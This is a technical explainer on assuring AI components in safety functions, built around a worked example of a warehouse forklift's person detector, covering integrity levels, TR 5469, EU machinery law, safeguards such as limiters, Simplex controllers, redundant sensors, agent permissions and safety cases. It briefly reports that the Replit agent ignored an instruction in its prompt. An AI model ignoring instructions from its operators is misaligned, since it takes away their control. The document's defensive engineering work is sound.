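IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, and level 4 is the strictest. The hourly limits below appear in Lundteigen's chapter, and the limits per demand also appear in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024).

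| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent to one failure in | Failures per demand, for rare demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 | 100,000 to 1 million hours | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 | 1 million to 10 million hours | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 | 10 million to 100 million hours | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 | 100 million to 1 billion hours | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

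The last column applies only to functions that have to act less than once a year on average, such as an emergency valve in a chemical plant. If the valve fails 1 time in 200 and the plant needs it once a year, it will fail to stop a dangerous event once every 200 years on average. Some industries rule out level 4 as unrealistic, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

The forklift's stop has to act every hour, so the hourly column applies. The limit of one failure in 2.5 million hours falls within level 2. This result depends on rough guesses. If half of all collisions caused serious injuries and the lamp made no difference, the limit would be one failure in 25 million hours, which is level 3.

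The detector alone misses one person per 1,000 hours, which is 100 times the upper bound of level 1 and 2,500 times the team's limit. Even with the lamp, a fleet of 1,000 forklifts would seriously injure about 50 people a year. A supplier could hide this by using the wrong column, where a miss rate of 0.0975% per demand falls just within level 3.

Cars and aircraft have their own grades. ISO 26262, the automotive standard based on IEC 61508, uses grades from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers derive the grade from severity, exposure and controllability, which is the chance that the driver or someone else can still prevent the harm. Aviation grades run the other way, from A, the strictest, to E. They depend mainly on the worst effect of a failure, so a function whose failure could bring down the aircraft normally needs an A. The automotive, aviation and IEC 61508 scales don't convert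 exactly into one another.

### Why the comparison is only illustrative

The hourly targets in IEC 61508 concern random hardware failures. Manufacturers know roughly how often a type of relay welds shut, even though nobody can predict when a particular one will, so engineers can add up the failure rates of all the parts.

The detector's misses are systematic failures. TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, defines these as failures with a deterministic link to a cause, which only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or something similar can eliminate. If the detector misses a crouching worker in one image, it will generally miss them again in the same image. A technician can replace a burnt-out camera chip, but replacing the detector with a fresh copy doesn't help, because the copy will miss the same things.

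The standard therefore sets requirements for how people develop software, and the required effort rises with the level. Lundteigen gives the example of a controller from the engineering company ABB, whose safety manual allows programs in one text-based language up to level 3 if they contain no loops, and programs in a flow-chart language only up to level 2. Such restrictions make a program easier to check, but a developer can comply with all of them without measuring a failure rate. A detector that missed only 1 person in 10 million would still not reach a level on that figure alone.

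The factor of 100 therefore doesn't show whether the forklift complies with IEC 61508. It is still a fair measure of the danger, since a person the detector misses is no safer than one for whom a relay fails. TR 5469 also mentions extending the statistical treatment of hardware failures to the environment in which an AI system works, and calls this relatively novel. The forklift's miss rate already depends on that idea, because people walk into the detector's fixed blind spots at random.

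### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 offers an example of a scheme for deciding which rules an AI component has to meet. One axis is the component's role:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Forklift example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | The detector triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A model reports that the camera lens is dirty |
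| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool writes part of the stopping software |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A tool suggests scenes for engineers to test |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A route planner avoids busy aisles, so the forklift has to stop for people less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it can't affect it | A model on another computer predicts battery life |

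The other axis is how far engineers can demonstrate the properties that safety requires. Class I components can follow existing functional-safety standards, such as a simple braking formula whose parameters an engineer chose, or learned from data and then checked. Class II components can't fully follow those standards, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk enough. For class III components, no such methods are known.

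| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards can apply | Existing standards plus requirements suited to the usage level | No accepted route |
| Level D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the model must also finish learning before it goes into use. It may keep learning in service only at level D.

A class III component has no route to acceptance because teams derive acceptance criteria from the methods they use to check each property, and class III lacks adequate methods. TR 5469 limits this judgement to the time of its publication, so a component could move to class II if researchers find suitable methods.

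One product can contain components of different classes. The code libraries that run a neural network are ordinary software and can be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III. TR 5469 gives no numerical boundary between those two classes, so two competent assessors could easily disagree about a particular detector. At level A1, the choice of class would determine whether the supplier has any route.

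### Classifying two forklift designs

Suppose the supplier sells a camera version and a scanner version of the forklift. In the camera version, the detector alone triggers the stop. In the scanner version, a laser scanner with conventional software stops the forklift for any obstacle, and the detector only slows the forklift earlier so that the load doesn't slide.

The detector in the camera version is at usage level A1. To claim class II, the supplier would have to show that its data, training and tests reduce the risk enough. Supporting a limit of 1 miss in 2.5 million would take about 7.5 million test encounters without a miss, or about 3,750 years for one forklift with one encounter an hour, 2,000 hours a year. The supplier would therefore have to rely heavily on evidence about how it built the detector. A detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 can't meet the limit, whatever its class.

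In the scanner version, the level 2 requirement applies to the scanner, its software and the brakes. The detector is at usage level C because it affects how often, and at what speed, the scanner has to stop the forklift. If the detector misses someone, the forklift arrives at full speed and the scanner still stops it. This makes the supplier's task much easier, but level C also has no route for a class III component. The supplier must still justify class II or separate the detector so completely that it qualifies for level D.

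The scanner version keeps this classification only while the scanner can stop the forklift from any speed the detector permits. If a later update let the forklift drive at 3 metres per second whenever the detector registered nobody, missing a person could leave the scanner too little distance to stop the forklift. The detector would then be making a safety decision again and would return to level A1.

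### Standards for AI in safety functions

TR 5469 is only a guide, but ISO and IEC are developing it into a series called TS 22440, with one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, experts on AI and on functional safety are writing the series in a joint working group. The requirements part became an official project in May 2024 (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*). The German standards body DIN describes that part as a companion to existing functional-safety standards, so it won't replace IEC 61508. The examples part has reached the committee draft stage, and voting on the draft closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*). Drafts at this stage can still change considerably.

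The car industry is further ahead. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its specification for AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It explains how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems and discusses the roles of numerical targets and qualitative arguments.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. The agency left more autonomous systems for later and proposed more formal specifications in November 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, requires several kinds of future aviation rules to take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

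### The EU Machinery Regulation

The most relevant law for the forklift is the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of product that an independent body must assess. Most are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts, but two cover safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", either as separate components or built into a machine.

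It is disputed whether this covers a detector that no longer learns after it leaves the factory. The testing company Intertek argues in *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* that it may, if training has taught the model to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells assessments, so it has a commercial interest in a broad reading. Under the regulation's general principles, quoted by the compliance firm IBF Solutions, manufacturers must consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour during the machine's lifetime. That wording better fits a model that keeps changing than one with fixed parameters.

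Oddly, though, the narrow reading would make assessment compulsory mainly for products that hardly anyone could justify selling, because TR 5469 has no route for a model that keeps learning while it performs a safety function. Until there is an authoritative answer, a supplier whose detector triggers the stop would be wise to plan for an independent assessment.

The answer also affects the forklift's status under the AI Act. A safety component of a machine counts as high-risk only if the machinery rules require an independent assessment. The Omnibus adds that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system used only for convenience or efficiency isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. In the scanner version of the forklift, the detector's legal status could therefore depend partly on the purpose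 the supplier states for it.

Most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, even for high-risk components. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks, notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. It gives vision systems that detect people as an example of the affected technology, and adds that the Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards for AI yet. In the meantime, manufacturers may use suitable standards adopted under the AI Act, and the regulation's general safety requirements apply regardless.

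### Whether integrity levels can fit a learned component

Lundteigen, a professor of functional safety in Norway, writes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI. She describes four ways a trained model struggles to meet the standard's expectations of safety software. The model's specification is only implicit in the training data. Reviewers can't search the model for design faults as they would ordinary code. It is too complex for anyone to understand and verify fully, and its behaviour may be unpredictable if the training data were incomplete or its performance degrades.

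Integrity levels give credit for careful development because reviews, simple code and clear specifications are known ways to prevent or find design faults. But a team could follow every recommended coding practice for the forklift's detector and still not know that it responds to orange vests.

Lundteigen also describes an earlier dispute that supporters of additional evidence can cite. In the 1980s, many engineers doubted that programmable controllers belonged in safety systems. They argued that relay circuits were easier to understand, that software faults could go unnoticed for years, and that software was too easy to change and had no mature development methods. Industry then developed suitable methods, and suppliers now sell controllers certified for level 3. TR 5469 takes a similar approach to class II, keeping the existing ideas about risk reduction and adding methods for data, training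 and testing.

The acceptance of controllers is an encouraging but incomplete precedent, because the methods behind it relied on written specifications and readable code. A person detector needs a different kind of evidence, and it isn't clear that enough of it exists. But IEC 61508 has never required a measured failure rate for ordinary software, so it would be inconsistent to reject a learned component merely because nobody can test it for 2.5 million hours.

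Keeping learned components out also has a drawback. Lundteigen acknowledges that AI may improve safety by handling more situations than its designers first considered. For example, a laser scanner that sweeps a single plane near the floor can miss someone leaning into the path from a ladder, but a camera might detect them.

The dispute depends mostly on whether good data, careful training and broad tests reliably predict low failure rates in untested conditions. For a modest requirement, or a detector at usage level C, they may well be enough. For the camera version of the forklift, the extra evidence would have to support a miss rate 2,500 times lower than the measured one, which better documentation can't do. The planned examples in TS 22440 could help if they include a class II component at usage level A1, but counts of how often such components later failed in service would help much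 more.

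## Safeguards placed around an AI component

The camera version of the forklift misses 1 person in 1,000, and its safety target allows 1 in 2.5 million. Better training is unlikely to close a gap that wide. The supplier can instead put safeguards around the detector, so that another part of the machine prevents the collision when the detector misses someone. Clause 10 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, prefers a fault-tolerant design to improving the model alone, and describes three forms of it:

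- a simpler back-up without AI, such as a second controller or a power cut, with a monitor that switches to it;
- a supervisor that keeps the model's outputs within safe limits;
- redundant components whose outputs the system combines.

One of these safeguards may be enough, or a team can use several. Each monitors only part of the situation, such as the camera image or the free space ahead, and catches only the failures that show up there. None of them makes the model verifiable. Peter Ladkin of the German engineering firm Causalis, who is critical of TR 5469's account of the architecture of machine-learning subsystems, says that how to verify these subsystems for safety-critical uses is still an open question.

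### Limits on what the model can command

A limiter checks each command the model sends to the motors and reduces any outside a safe range. It catches dangerous commands whatever their cause, whether the detector missed a person or someone tampered with the software.

The forklift's limiter could use a laser scanner to measure the free distance ahead. The scanner needs 0.1 seconds for a sweep and the brakes need 0.3 seconds to respond. With half a metre of clearance, a forklift travelling at *v* metres per second therefore needs

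> 0.5 + 0.4*v* + *v*² / 3 metres

The forklift needs 1.2 metres of free distance at 1 metre per second, 2.6 metres at 2 and 4.7 metres at 3. The limiter allows only speeds for which there is enough free distance. These distances have to include braking because the forklift keeps moving after the command changes, so a limit on the command alone would come too late.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a small rover with a similar limiter. A neural network drives it along a corridor, while a separate program, which receives only distances measured by laser, divides the space around it into three zones. The program limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second when there is an obstacle in the outer zone and to 1 metre per second when there is one in the middle zone, and it triggers a stop when there is one in the nearest zone. When the researchers threw a cardboard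 box in front of the rover, the program triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. They also simulated a cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands, and the program slowed the rover enough for it to finish the course without hitting anything. These were individual runs, so they show that the limiter can work but not how often it fails.

The researchers kept the side zones small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. Likewise, if the forklift's limiter applied the formula in every direction, the forklift could never enter an aisle with shelves half a metre away on either side. TR 5469 describes the general problem that overly simple limits make the model behave like the limiter, which leaves little reason to have the model.

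### A simple controller that takes over

In the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, a simpler controller can replace the model entirely. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lists three parts: a high-performance controller, a high-assurance controller and a decision module. The high-assurance controller may be slow or clumsy, but engineers can verify it. The decision module monitors the machine and switches to the high-assurance controller when the high-performance controller's actions could become unsafe. The module switches back once the machine is safe and stable.

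The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still recover. In another experiment from the rover study, a neural network balanced a pendulum on a rotating arm. The researchers calculated an index that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which they expected the simple controller to recover. The module switched to the simple controller when the index reached 1, but returned control to the network only once the index had fallen to 0.1, to keep the two from alternating rapidly. The module also checked that the network's commands arrived on time, which catches frozen software that a check of the camera image would miss.

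Earlier tests help set the switching rules. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the known failure modes and thresholds come from testing, and the safety constraints from formal verification. For the forklift, the low-light trials could determine how dark an aisle has to be before the simple controller takes over.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, measured what this kind of protection achieves and costs in a driving simulator. Their safety layer finds obstacles in laser scans by geometry alone. Its designers can prove that it detects any obstacle with a height of at least

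> *k* × distance + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With made-up values of 0.05 for *k* and 0.1 metres for *b*, the forklift's scanner would detect a person lying on the floor, 25 centimetres high, from 3 metres away. That is far enough at 2 metres per second, when the forklift needs 2.6 metres, but not at 3.

The researchers made the car's neural network drive as if an obstacle weren't there, and ran each design ten times:

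| Design | Collisions with an obstacle in the car's own lane | Routes completed with an obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With a plain safety layer | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With a safety layer that uses lane positions | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The plain safety layer prevented every collision, but it stopped the car for a harmless obstacle in nine runs out of ten. The improved version gets lane positions from the neural network and, if the obstacle is in the next lane, eases off the throttle instead of braking hard.

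Ten runs without a collision show only that, at 95% confidence, fewer than 26% of such runs would end in one. The proof supports the design better, but it assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away. A worker walking towards the forklift at 1 metre per second covers about 1.7 metres while it stops, so the scanner has to detect obstacles that much further ahead.

The improved version also relies on correct lane positions. Bansal and colleagues argue that this preserves the original guarantee because lane detection is independent of obstacle detection. That independence is doubtful in practice, since the same network produces both outputs from the same camera and laser data, and a dirty lens could spoil both. The researchers acknowledge that if both outputs are wrong, the improved version may be riskier than the plain one. A forklift supplier might similarly be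 tempted to let the detector overrule the scanner whenever it identifies an obstacle as a strip of hanging plastic. The scanner would then no longer protect a person whom the detector mistakes for plastic.

Even the basic design takes work to build. On the rover, the safety program needed its own operating system, two processor cores, and separate connections to the laser and the motors. The researchers needed several attempts to divide up the hardware.

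### Checks for unfamiliar inputs

A check for unfamiliar inputs compares each camera image with the training data and slows the forklift if the difference is too large. It could react to a flooded floor or a smeared lens before the detector misses anyone. A minimum brightness isn't enough, because a bright image can still show something new. TR 5469 describes simple limits like this as unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data and suggests anomaly detection, which looks for unusual combinations of features. The model's confidence is easier to obtain but often a poor signal, because classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

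To judge such a check, the team has to measure how many of the detector's misses it flags and how many false alarms it raises. If a fifth of the misses involve unfamiliar images and the check flags 90% of those, it catches 18% of all misses. The rate of uncaught misses then falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,200. The check doesn't help when the detector misses a worker crouching in a dim aisle if the training data already contain thousands of similar images. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 normal frames, it raises as many as 288 false alarms in an eight-hour shift.

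A fair test uses kinds of images that the engineers kept out of both the training data and their work on the check. If they tuned the check on photographs of fog, a high score on fog is weak evidence that it will work on wet floors. They should also count how many of the detector's misses the check catches, not just how many strange images it flags, since the detector may handle many strange images correctly. A check on single images can't replace monitoring for drift, because a warehouse that darkens slowly may never produce an image that looks unusual.

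### Two sensors and the causes they share

The supplier could add a heat-sensing camera that misses 1 person in 100 and let either camera stop the forklift. The new camera is ten times worse than the detector, but it can still help a great deal. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person with a probability of

> 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. But suppose 5% of the detector's misses have a cause that also blinds the heat camera, such as a film of dust on both lenses:

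| Cause of the detector's miss | Detector's misses per 100,000 people | Share that the heat camera also misses | Both miss, per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the heat camera | 5 | All | 5 |
| Anything else | 95 | 1 in 100 | 0.95 |
| Total | 100 | | 5.95 |

The joint rate is about 6 in 100,000, six times the figure for independent errors, and 84% of it comes from the shared cause. A much better heat camera, one that missed only 1 person in 1,000, would reduce the rate only to 5.1 in 100,000. Halving the share of misses with a common cause, perhaps by cleaning the lenses more often, would reduce it to 3.5 in 100,000. None of these combinations comes close to the forklift's target, which would allow the heat camera to miss only 1 in 2,500 of the people the detector misses.

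Errors can coincide even if no single event causes them. For example, a second ordinary camera might miss 0.5% of people in good light and 10.5% in low light, which is also 1% overall. If the two cameras' errors are independent within each kind of light, about 5.5 people in 100,000 are still missed by both. Nearly all of these misses happen in low light, where both cameras perform worst.

How the system combines the two sensors matters too. If the forklift stopped only when both sensors detected a person, isolated false alarms would rarely stop it. But it would also fail to stop for anyone either sensor missed, which is about 1.1% of people, or 11 times as many as with the detector alone.

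### How often separate versions fail together

One kind of redundancy in TR 5469 is N-version programming, the method Butler and Finelli examined, in which a system votes among separately written versions of a program. The report describes these versions as unlikely to make errors on the same test cases, but the evidence for this is poor.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson reported a test in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and all but four were correct more than 99.9% of the time. Yet on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. The paper's test statistic implies that independent failures would have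 produced only about 126 such inputs.

The students had made similar mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a wrong answer when the computer works with limited precision. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Students at different universities shared faults too, so separating the teams was not enough to prevent this. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed these shared faults and concluded that minor changes to the development environment would not reduce them much.

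Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, giving the same specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Many agents had made the same geometry mistake, calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

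Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that decided by majority. These averages exaggerate the benefit, though, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the total. Without it, the average for single programs is about 173. Voting works well when one program is bad, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the programs in the group share.

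Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 language models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When the programs came from a single model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

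Language models that answer questions directly also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The vote probably did worse partly because each weak model's vote counted as much as a strong model's.

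Buying models from different suppliers doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the two models have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when both were wrong, so the problem may grow as models improve.

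These studies cover programs and written answers, so they give no figure for the forklift's cameras, but they suggest that a second neural network trained on the same photographs would add little protection. Different kinds of sensor are a better choice, and TR 5469 also recommends different teams, training data and labelling rules.

The supplier can measure the overlap directly by testing the heat camera on people whom the detector misses. If the camera registers all of the first 59, the supplier can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of such people. The target requires a miss rate of 1 in 2,500, and to support that claim the camera would have to register about 7,500 of them in a row. The detector would take about 7.5 million hours to produce that many misses, so nearly all of them would have to come from staged encounters.

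### The harm of needless stops

Any safeguard that can stop the forklift will sometimes stop it unnecessarily. Loads can fall during these stops, and the team should count the resulting injuries together with injuries to people the system failed to detect.

In the earlier calculation with the warning lamp, 1 in 40 people in the path would be seriously injured if the forklift didn't stop. With one encounter an hour, the detector's misses therefore cause 25 serious injuries per million hours. Suppose the heat camera adds three needless stops per eight-hour shift, and 1 in 100,000 abrupt stops seriously injures someone. A more sensitive setting cuts the heat camera's ordinary misses from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 but doubles its needless stops.

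| Design | Serious injuries from misses, per million hours | Serious injuries from added needless stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| With the heat camera | 1.5 | 3.75 | 5.2 |
| With the heat camera on the sensitive setting | 1.4 | 7.5 | 8.9 |

The heat camera prevents about four fifths of the injuries, but most of the rest come from its needless stops. The sensitive setting makes things worse because it doesn't address the shared causes behind most joint misses. Three needless stops a shift are also more than the purpose statement allows, and staff may well cover or disconnect a camera that keeps interrupting their work.

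If only the heat camera detects someone far away, the forklift can reduce this harm by slowing gradually and saving full braking for short distances. The improved safety layer in the driving simulator worked similarly. The supplier would need to test gradual braking separately, because it uses up some of the distance available for a full stop.

### Handing over to a person

People can handle situations that nobody planned for, but often not quickly enough. The forklift has less than 0.8 seconds to detect a person and trigger a stop. If a remote supervisor takes five seconds to look up, understand the scene and press a button, the forklift travels 10 metres. It therefore has to stop before alerting the supervisor. The rover also stops first, and an operator must acknowledge the safety stop before the neural network can drive again.

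The supervisor can also be wrong, as Waymo's remote assistant was about the school bus in Austin. A supervisor who sees only the forklift's dim camera image may miss the same worker that the detector missed, which makes the image another shared cause of failure. A separate ceiling camera would reduce this risk.

The supervisor's workload also matters. If one supervisor looks after 20 forklifts, and each needs three minutes of attention every two hours, the supervisor is busy half the time. About half the requests then arrive while they're dealing with another one. If a power failure doubles the number of requests, the supervisor has no spare time and the queue keeps growing.

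To test the handover, the warehouse can stage problems without warning during ordinary shifts, including the last hours of the night, and record how long the supervisor takes to decide and whether the decision is right. Some tests should involve several requests at once. If the supervisor makes three wrong decisions in sixty staged problems, the observed error rate is 5%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 12%.

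### Permissions, confirmation and undo for agents

The warehouse's delivery agent can cancel the wrong delivery or write to the wrong customer, though it can't physically injure anyone. Its safeguards belong in the ordinary software between the agent and its tools, where they can check every call.

Narrow permissions limit what the agent can do. The booking system could let it read and move the current customer's bookings and refuse everything else. These limits hold whether the agent misread a request or invented one. An instruction in the agent's prompt is a much weaker safeguard, and the Replit agent ignored one. With narrow permissions, a person has to handle legitimate requests the agent isn't allowed to carry out, such as merging two customers' deliveries. They also don't prevent mistakes the agent makes within its permissions, such as moving the wrong booking for the right customer.

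Confirmation can catch some of those mistakes before an irreversible action. Customers can often check a request better than staff because they know what they asked for. The software should build the confirmation message from the booking record and the requested change, because the agent's own summary may repeat its mistake. If the agent gets 1 cancellation in 50 wrong and customers notice four fifths of the errors, 1 cancellation in 250 still goes wrong. Requests for confirmation should be rare, because people who must approve every small change may start approving them all without reading.

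Reversible operations leave time to notice an error. The system could mark a booking as cancelled rather than delete it, keep its old details and hold the loading bay for an hour. It could also delay outgoing emails for ten minutes. However, other customers cannot use a bay while it is held, and an email cannot be undone once someone has read it, nor can a delivery that has reached the wrong address.

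A separate gate can also assess each proposed action before it takes effect. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes one for changes that agents propose to cloud systems. The gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement of whether a change is sensible remains probabilistic. If language models make that judgement, they may make the same errors as the agent, so the warehouse shouldn't treat their approval as an independent check. A permission that blocks the action altogether doesn't have this weakness.

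### Choosing a safeguard

The choice of safeguard starts with the failure it is meant to address. The tests in the last column are for the forklift and the delivery agent. Each test should also count needless stops or refusals.

| Failure | Safeguard | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| The model commands an unsafe speed | A limiter based on free distance | Runs towards a dummy with the model's command fixed at maximum speed |
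| The detector misses a person in familiar conditions | A different kind of sensor that can stop the forklift | The share of the detector's known misses that the sensor registers |
| One cause blinds both sensors | Separate power supplies, lens cleaning, and a stop if either sensor reports a fault | Trials with dust, glare and power cuts while both sensors run |
| The image is unlike the training data | A check that slows the forklift | The share of misses it flags in conditions that its developers never used |
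| The model freezes or responds late | A simple controller that takes over | Stops in time after someone cuts off the model's commands at full speed |
| The forklift can't resolve a situation | A stop, followed by a request to a person | Response times and correct decisions in unannounced tests, including busy periods |
| The agent attempts something outside its job | Narrow permissions | Refusal of every forbidden action when a tester tries it with the agent's login |
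| The agent attempts a wrong action that nobody can undo | Confirmation by someone who knows the right answer | The share of deliberately wrong requests that people reject |
| The agent makes a wrong change that the system can undo | Stored old details and a waiting period | Complete restoration of altered test bookings, and the time people take to notice errors |

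## Joining the evidence into a decision to release

The forklift's supplier now has test results, a plan for updates, monitoring rules and safeguards. Someone still has to decide whether these together justify letting the machine work near people. An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When it concerns safety, engineers usually call it a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A case for driving the forklift in the warehouse's main hall therefore does not support driving it in the yard.

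### Claims, evidence and doubts

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the forklift stops before it touches anyone in its path". The evidence might be a set of stopping trials. The argument is the reasoning for why those trials are a good enough reason to believe the claim. The assumptions are what the team takes as given, such as that the forklift encounters a person once an hour.

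The case should also list the doubts that could defeat it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute built a method around such doubts, which they call defeaters. Defeaters take three forms:

- The claim may be false. A worker leans into the path from a ladder, and the forklift hits them.
- The evidence may be wrong. The test dummy reflects laser light better than dark overalls do, so the scanner registered it sooner than it would register a worker.
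- The evidence may be right without supporting the claim. Every trial used new tyres, and the forklift needs more distance to stop on worn ones.

The team can answer a doubt with more evidence, weaken the claim, or leave the doubt in the case for the person who decides on the release.

### A short case for the forklift

Suppose the supplier wants to release the scanner version of the forklift, in which a laser scanner triggers the stop and the camera-based detector only slows the forklift earlier. The main claim is that the forklift, when used as its purpose statement describes, seriously injures at most one person per 100 million hours. The supporting figures are again made up for this example.

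| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner, its software and the brakes fail to stop the forklift for at most 1 person in 2.5 million | Failure calculations that give one dangerous failure in 4 million hours, and 200 stopping trials | One person an hour enters the path | Worn tyres may lengthen the stopping distance |
| The detector can't delay or cancel the scanner's stop | A review of the wiring, and trials with the detector frozen or switched off | The top speed stays at 2 metres per second | A later update could raise the speed |
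| The scanner's beam reaches everyone in the path | A survey of the hall, and a ban on ladders in the forklift's aisles | Staff obey the ban | Someone may lean in from a shelf |
| Needless stops don't make the forklift too dangerous | A pilot with fewer than one needless stop per shift | Loads are no heavier than in the pilot | Sudden stops may throw a load onto someone |

The first claim needs both kinds of evidence. The trials check the stopping distance, but 200 are far too few to confirm the failure rate. A certificate for safety integrity level 2 wouldn't confirm it either, because that level permits up to one dangerous failure in a million hours.

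The evidence for the last claim doesn't support it. The purpose statement allows one needless stop per eight-hour shift, and the pilot met that limit. But the earlier calculation for the heat camera assumed that 1 in 100,000 abrupt stops seriously injures someone. At that rate, one needless abrupt stop per shift would cause 1.25 serious injuries per million hours, which is 125 times the 0.01 that the main claim allows.

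This is easy to overlook when different people set the two limits. The warehouse may have chosen a limit of one stop per shift to keep the pallets moving, while safety engineers based the tolerable injury rate on collisions. Each limit looks reasonable on its own, so the problem becomes apparent only when someone has to use the first as evidence for the second.

A longer pilot wouldn't help, because no warehouse could count enough abrupt stops to confirm that injuries are rare enough. With one such stop per shift, no more than 1 in 12.5 million could be allowed to injure anyone, even if collisions never injured anyone. The supplier has to change the machine, perhaps by adding clamps that hold the load or making it brake gradually for distant obstacles. It could also narrow the claim and release the forklift only for strapped loads carried close to the floor, once trials show that such loads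 stay in place.

### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600 is a standard for driverless vehicles and similar products, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. The developer writes a safety case for the whole product, including its maintenance and the people who support it, and an independent assessor checks the case. The standard contains long lists of things to consider, such as unusual road users and failing sensors, and it lets the developer explain why an item doesn't apply for many of them. The developer also chooses safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show if a claim in the case proved false in service. For the forklift, one indicator could be the number of people the scanner first detects at less than the full stopping distance.

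UL 4600 sets no tolerable accident rate or minimum number of test miles, so two developers could follow it and accept very different risks. There is also little public evidence of its effect on accidents, because companies rarely publish their complete safety cases. Without the full case, outsiders couldn't tell who was right when Aurora, an American driverless truck company, disagreed with its truck's manufacturer, PACCAR. In spring 2025, Aurora announced that it had completed the safety case for its first route and began driverless deliveries in Texas. Within weeks, it put an observer in the driver's seat at PACCAR's request. PACCAR was concerned about prototype parts in the truck, while Aurora maintained that the observer wasn't necessary for safety.

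AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a free method from the University of York. It covers only the learned component and has six stages, each of which produces a part of the argument and its evidence:

1. The team takes the component's safety requirements from the analysis of the whole system. For the camera version of the forklift, one was to register each person in at least one of seven frames.
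2. It turns them into requirements that someone can test on a model, such as a maximum miss rate in each kind of light.
3. It specifies and collects data, and justifies why they are suitable.
4. It trains the model and records the reasons for its choices.
5. It tests the model on data that the developers did not use.
6. It installs the model in the system and checks how the system copes with the model's errors.

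If a stage fails, the team goes back to an earlier one. A team that finds too many misses in low light may need to collect new photographs or, if the rest of the machine can compensate, relax the requirement.

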